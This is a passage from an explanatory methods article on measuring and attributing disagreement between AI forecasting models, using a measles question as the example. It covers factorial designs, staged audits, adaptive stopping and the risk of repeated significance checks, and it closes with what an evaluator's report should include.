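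share of cause *i* = (1/*k*!) Σ (reduction in the gap when the evaluator removes cause *i*)

The sum covers all *k*! orders of the *k* causes. In the example, criteria account for (0.12 + 0.04)/2 = 0.08 and evidence for (0.14 + 0.06)/2 = 0.10. These shares add to 0.18 and don't depend on the order. But averaging divides the overlap between the two causes equally, so the evaluator should also publish all four gaps.

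Testing every combination, as in the table, is called a *factorial design*. It also gives more precise shares, because each share uses all four gaps. With 16 runs per model in each cell, the standard error of a share is 0.035, compared with 0.05 when the evaluator goes through the tests once. The overlap is harder to measure, and here it is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.07.

A real factorial experiment, Chong's (2026) *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, had a similar problem. It tested four features of a system that answers questions from documents. Using tables of contents to find relevant pages raised answer quality by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but only by about 0.06 when the system also checked its answers for completeness. Of the eleven interactions between features, this was the only one whose 95% interval excluded zero. One such result in eleven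 is about what chance would produce, so Chong calls the overlap between the two features suggestive rather than established.

There are 2*ᵏ* combinations of *k* causes, so testing wording, criteria and evidence takes eight. Choosing a subset carefully can reduce the number of combinations to test. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested 8 of the 16 combinations of four components and could separate each component's average effect from the interactions between pairs.

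Every combination also has to make sense. If the evaluator found the shared file by searching for the clarified question, giving models that file alongside the original question would reveal the clarification. Mei and Lin recommend treating inputs that depend on each other like this as a single cause.

### A cheaper sequence for large sets

Testing one question as in the first table takes 128 answers: 16 runs for each of two models in four tests. For 300 items, that is 38,400 answers. An evaluator who mainly wants to know which disagreements are substantive can use a shorter sequence:

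1. **Rerun every item.** Ask each model the question in four wordings, once each. Stop if the average gap is below 0.10.
2. **Read the items that remain.** Someone who doesn't know which model gave which answer clarifies the criteria where necessary. Stop if nobody can settle what the question means.
3. **Apply both fixes at once.** Give the models the clarified criteria and a shared file, with 16 runs each. If the gap is too small to matter, stop without working out which fix removed it.
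4. **Study the causes in a sample.** Choose 30 of the items from step 3 at random and test the other three combinations of criteria and evidence.

If 90 of the 300 items stop at the first step and 30 at the second, the remaining 180 need 5,760 answers in step 3. The whole sequence then takes 11,040 answers, less than a third of the full total.

The first step will miss some real disagreements. With four runs per model, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.07, so an item with a true gap of 0.20 has about an 8% chance of a measured gap below 0.10. The evaluator can estimate how many real disagreements were missed by running a random sample of the 90 through the remaining steps.

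The number of runs can also vary between items. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops rerunning an item once its score estimate is precise enough or has stopped getting more precise. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned runs each, the software cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% and changed the overall score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those tests measured average scores, so the reduction may be smaller when the evaluator needs a precise gap for every item.

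Pilditch's software stops less readily when a model almost always fails, because a rare success could be important. Forecast audits need similar caution with erratic models. A model like DeepSeek could answer 0 four times and then 100, so four identical answers don't prove that its forecast is stable.

Stopping as soon as the gap looks significant is much riskier. Suppose two models have the same true average, and the evaluator checks after 4, 8, 12 and 16 runs, stopping if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The chance of a false finding is about 13%, rather than 5% with a single check. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals can fail under repeated checking.

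With four planned checks, requiring a gap of at least 2.5 standard errors at each one keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5%. Other methods let the evaluator check at any time but require stronger evidence. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that one such method roughly doubled the threshold, which would make the measles gap too small to detect.

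### Can an audit remove too much?

Critics could object that a clarified question is a different question. Small additions to a prompt can change how a model interprets it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a Russian question meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. The model gave the number of eggs when the prompt contained no worked examples, the breeding season with one example, and the incubation time with two.

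A clarification can also hint at the answer. A rule about cases published in January may suggest that the count will be close to 2,000, since otherwise the rule would hardly matter. The evaluator can test for this by writing two clarifications, one that includes the January cases and one that excludes them. If the gap narrows equally under both, a hint towards yes or no is an unlikely explanation. Even with this test and a control rewording, the result applies only to the clarified question, and the evaluator should say so.

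Shared evidence may also force models to agree. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that forecasters who read the same documents will make highly correlated errors. Tao and colleagues' results seem to support this. When four models read the same evidence, their Brier scores differed by at most 0.027, while changing the search service moved one model's score by up to 0.043.

However, each of those ranges depends heavily on one outlier. The range across search services falls to 0.006 without the worst service, and the range across models falls to 0.003 without the worst model. Models with similar average scores can also disagree on individual questions. When Yang and colleagues gave models identical news and prices, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout had the second-largest average difference of any pair, despite belonging to the same family.

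Giving systems the same evidence therefore doesn't generally make them agree, but a particular file might, even if it leaves out market prices and other people's forecasts. To check, the evaluator can repeat the test with a second file from different sources and see whether the gap returns.

Discarding ambiguous items can make models seem to agree more than they do. Suppose the models split on 100 of 1,000 items, and the evaluator discards 40 of those as ambiguous. If the other 60 are substantive disagreements, the reported rate is 60 out of 960, or 6.3%. But if 15 of the discarded items also contain a substantive disagreement, the rate in the full set is 75 out of 1,000, or 7.5%.

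Clarifying such items is better than discarding them. If nobody can clarify them, the evaluator can report a range, as Nakamura and colleagues do for ambiguous texts. Counting the 40 first as agreements and then as disagreements gives a range of 6% to 10%. Nakamura and colleagues advise treating doubtful cases as ambiguous, because wrongly labeling a case ambiguous only widens the range, while missing an ambiguous case can make it too narrow.

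Finally, a model's habit of reading a question in a particular way may matter to users even if it isn't a belief about the world. People who ask the original measles question, without the clarified criteria or the shared file, will get an average of 0.68 from Model 1 and 0.38 from Model 2. A company choosing a chatbot for its staff may care more about this gap of 0.30 than the one of 0.12. A researcher who wants to know whether the models expect different outbreaks needs the smaller gap. An evaluator who publishes both doesn't have to decide which is the "real" disagreement.

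### What should the evaluator report?

Readers need enough detail to repeat the tests and to judge whether the evaluator chose the methods after seeing the results. Zhang and Yang's study of AI judges is a good example. They fixed their prompts and analysis before each stage, logged 17 later changes to the plan, and listed every test, including those that found nothing. They also released all 14,882 of the judges' replies.

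For the measles question, a report should contain:

| Part of the report | Details |
|---|---|
| Runs | Model versions, dates and settings; all 16 answers from each model in each test |
| Prompts | The original prompt and all 16 wordings in full |
| Exact criteria | The original question, the clarified version and any control text |
| Evidence supplied | The shared file, the date on which the evaluator saved each page, and logs of the models' own searches |
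| Gap after each test | 0.47, 0.36, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, with standard errors and the order of the tests; also 0.16 for shared evidence without clarified criteria |
| Number of items tested | 300, with the correction for multiple tests |
| Items discarded, with reasons | 90 with a gap below 0.10 in fresh runs; 30 that nobody could clarify |
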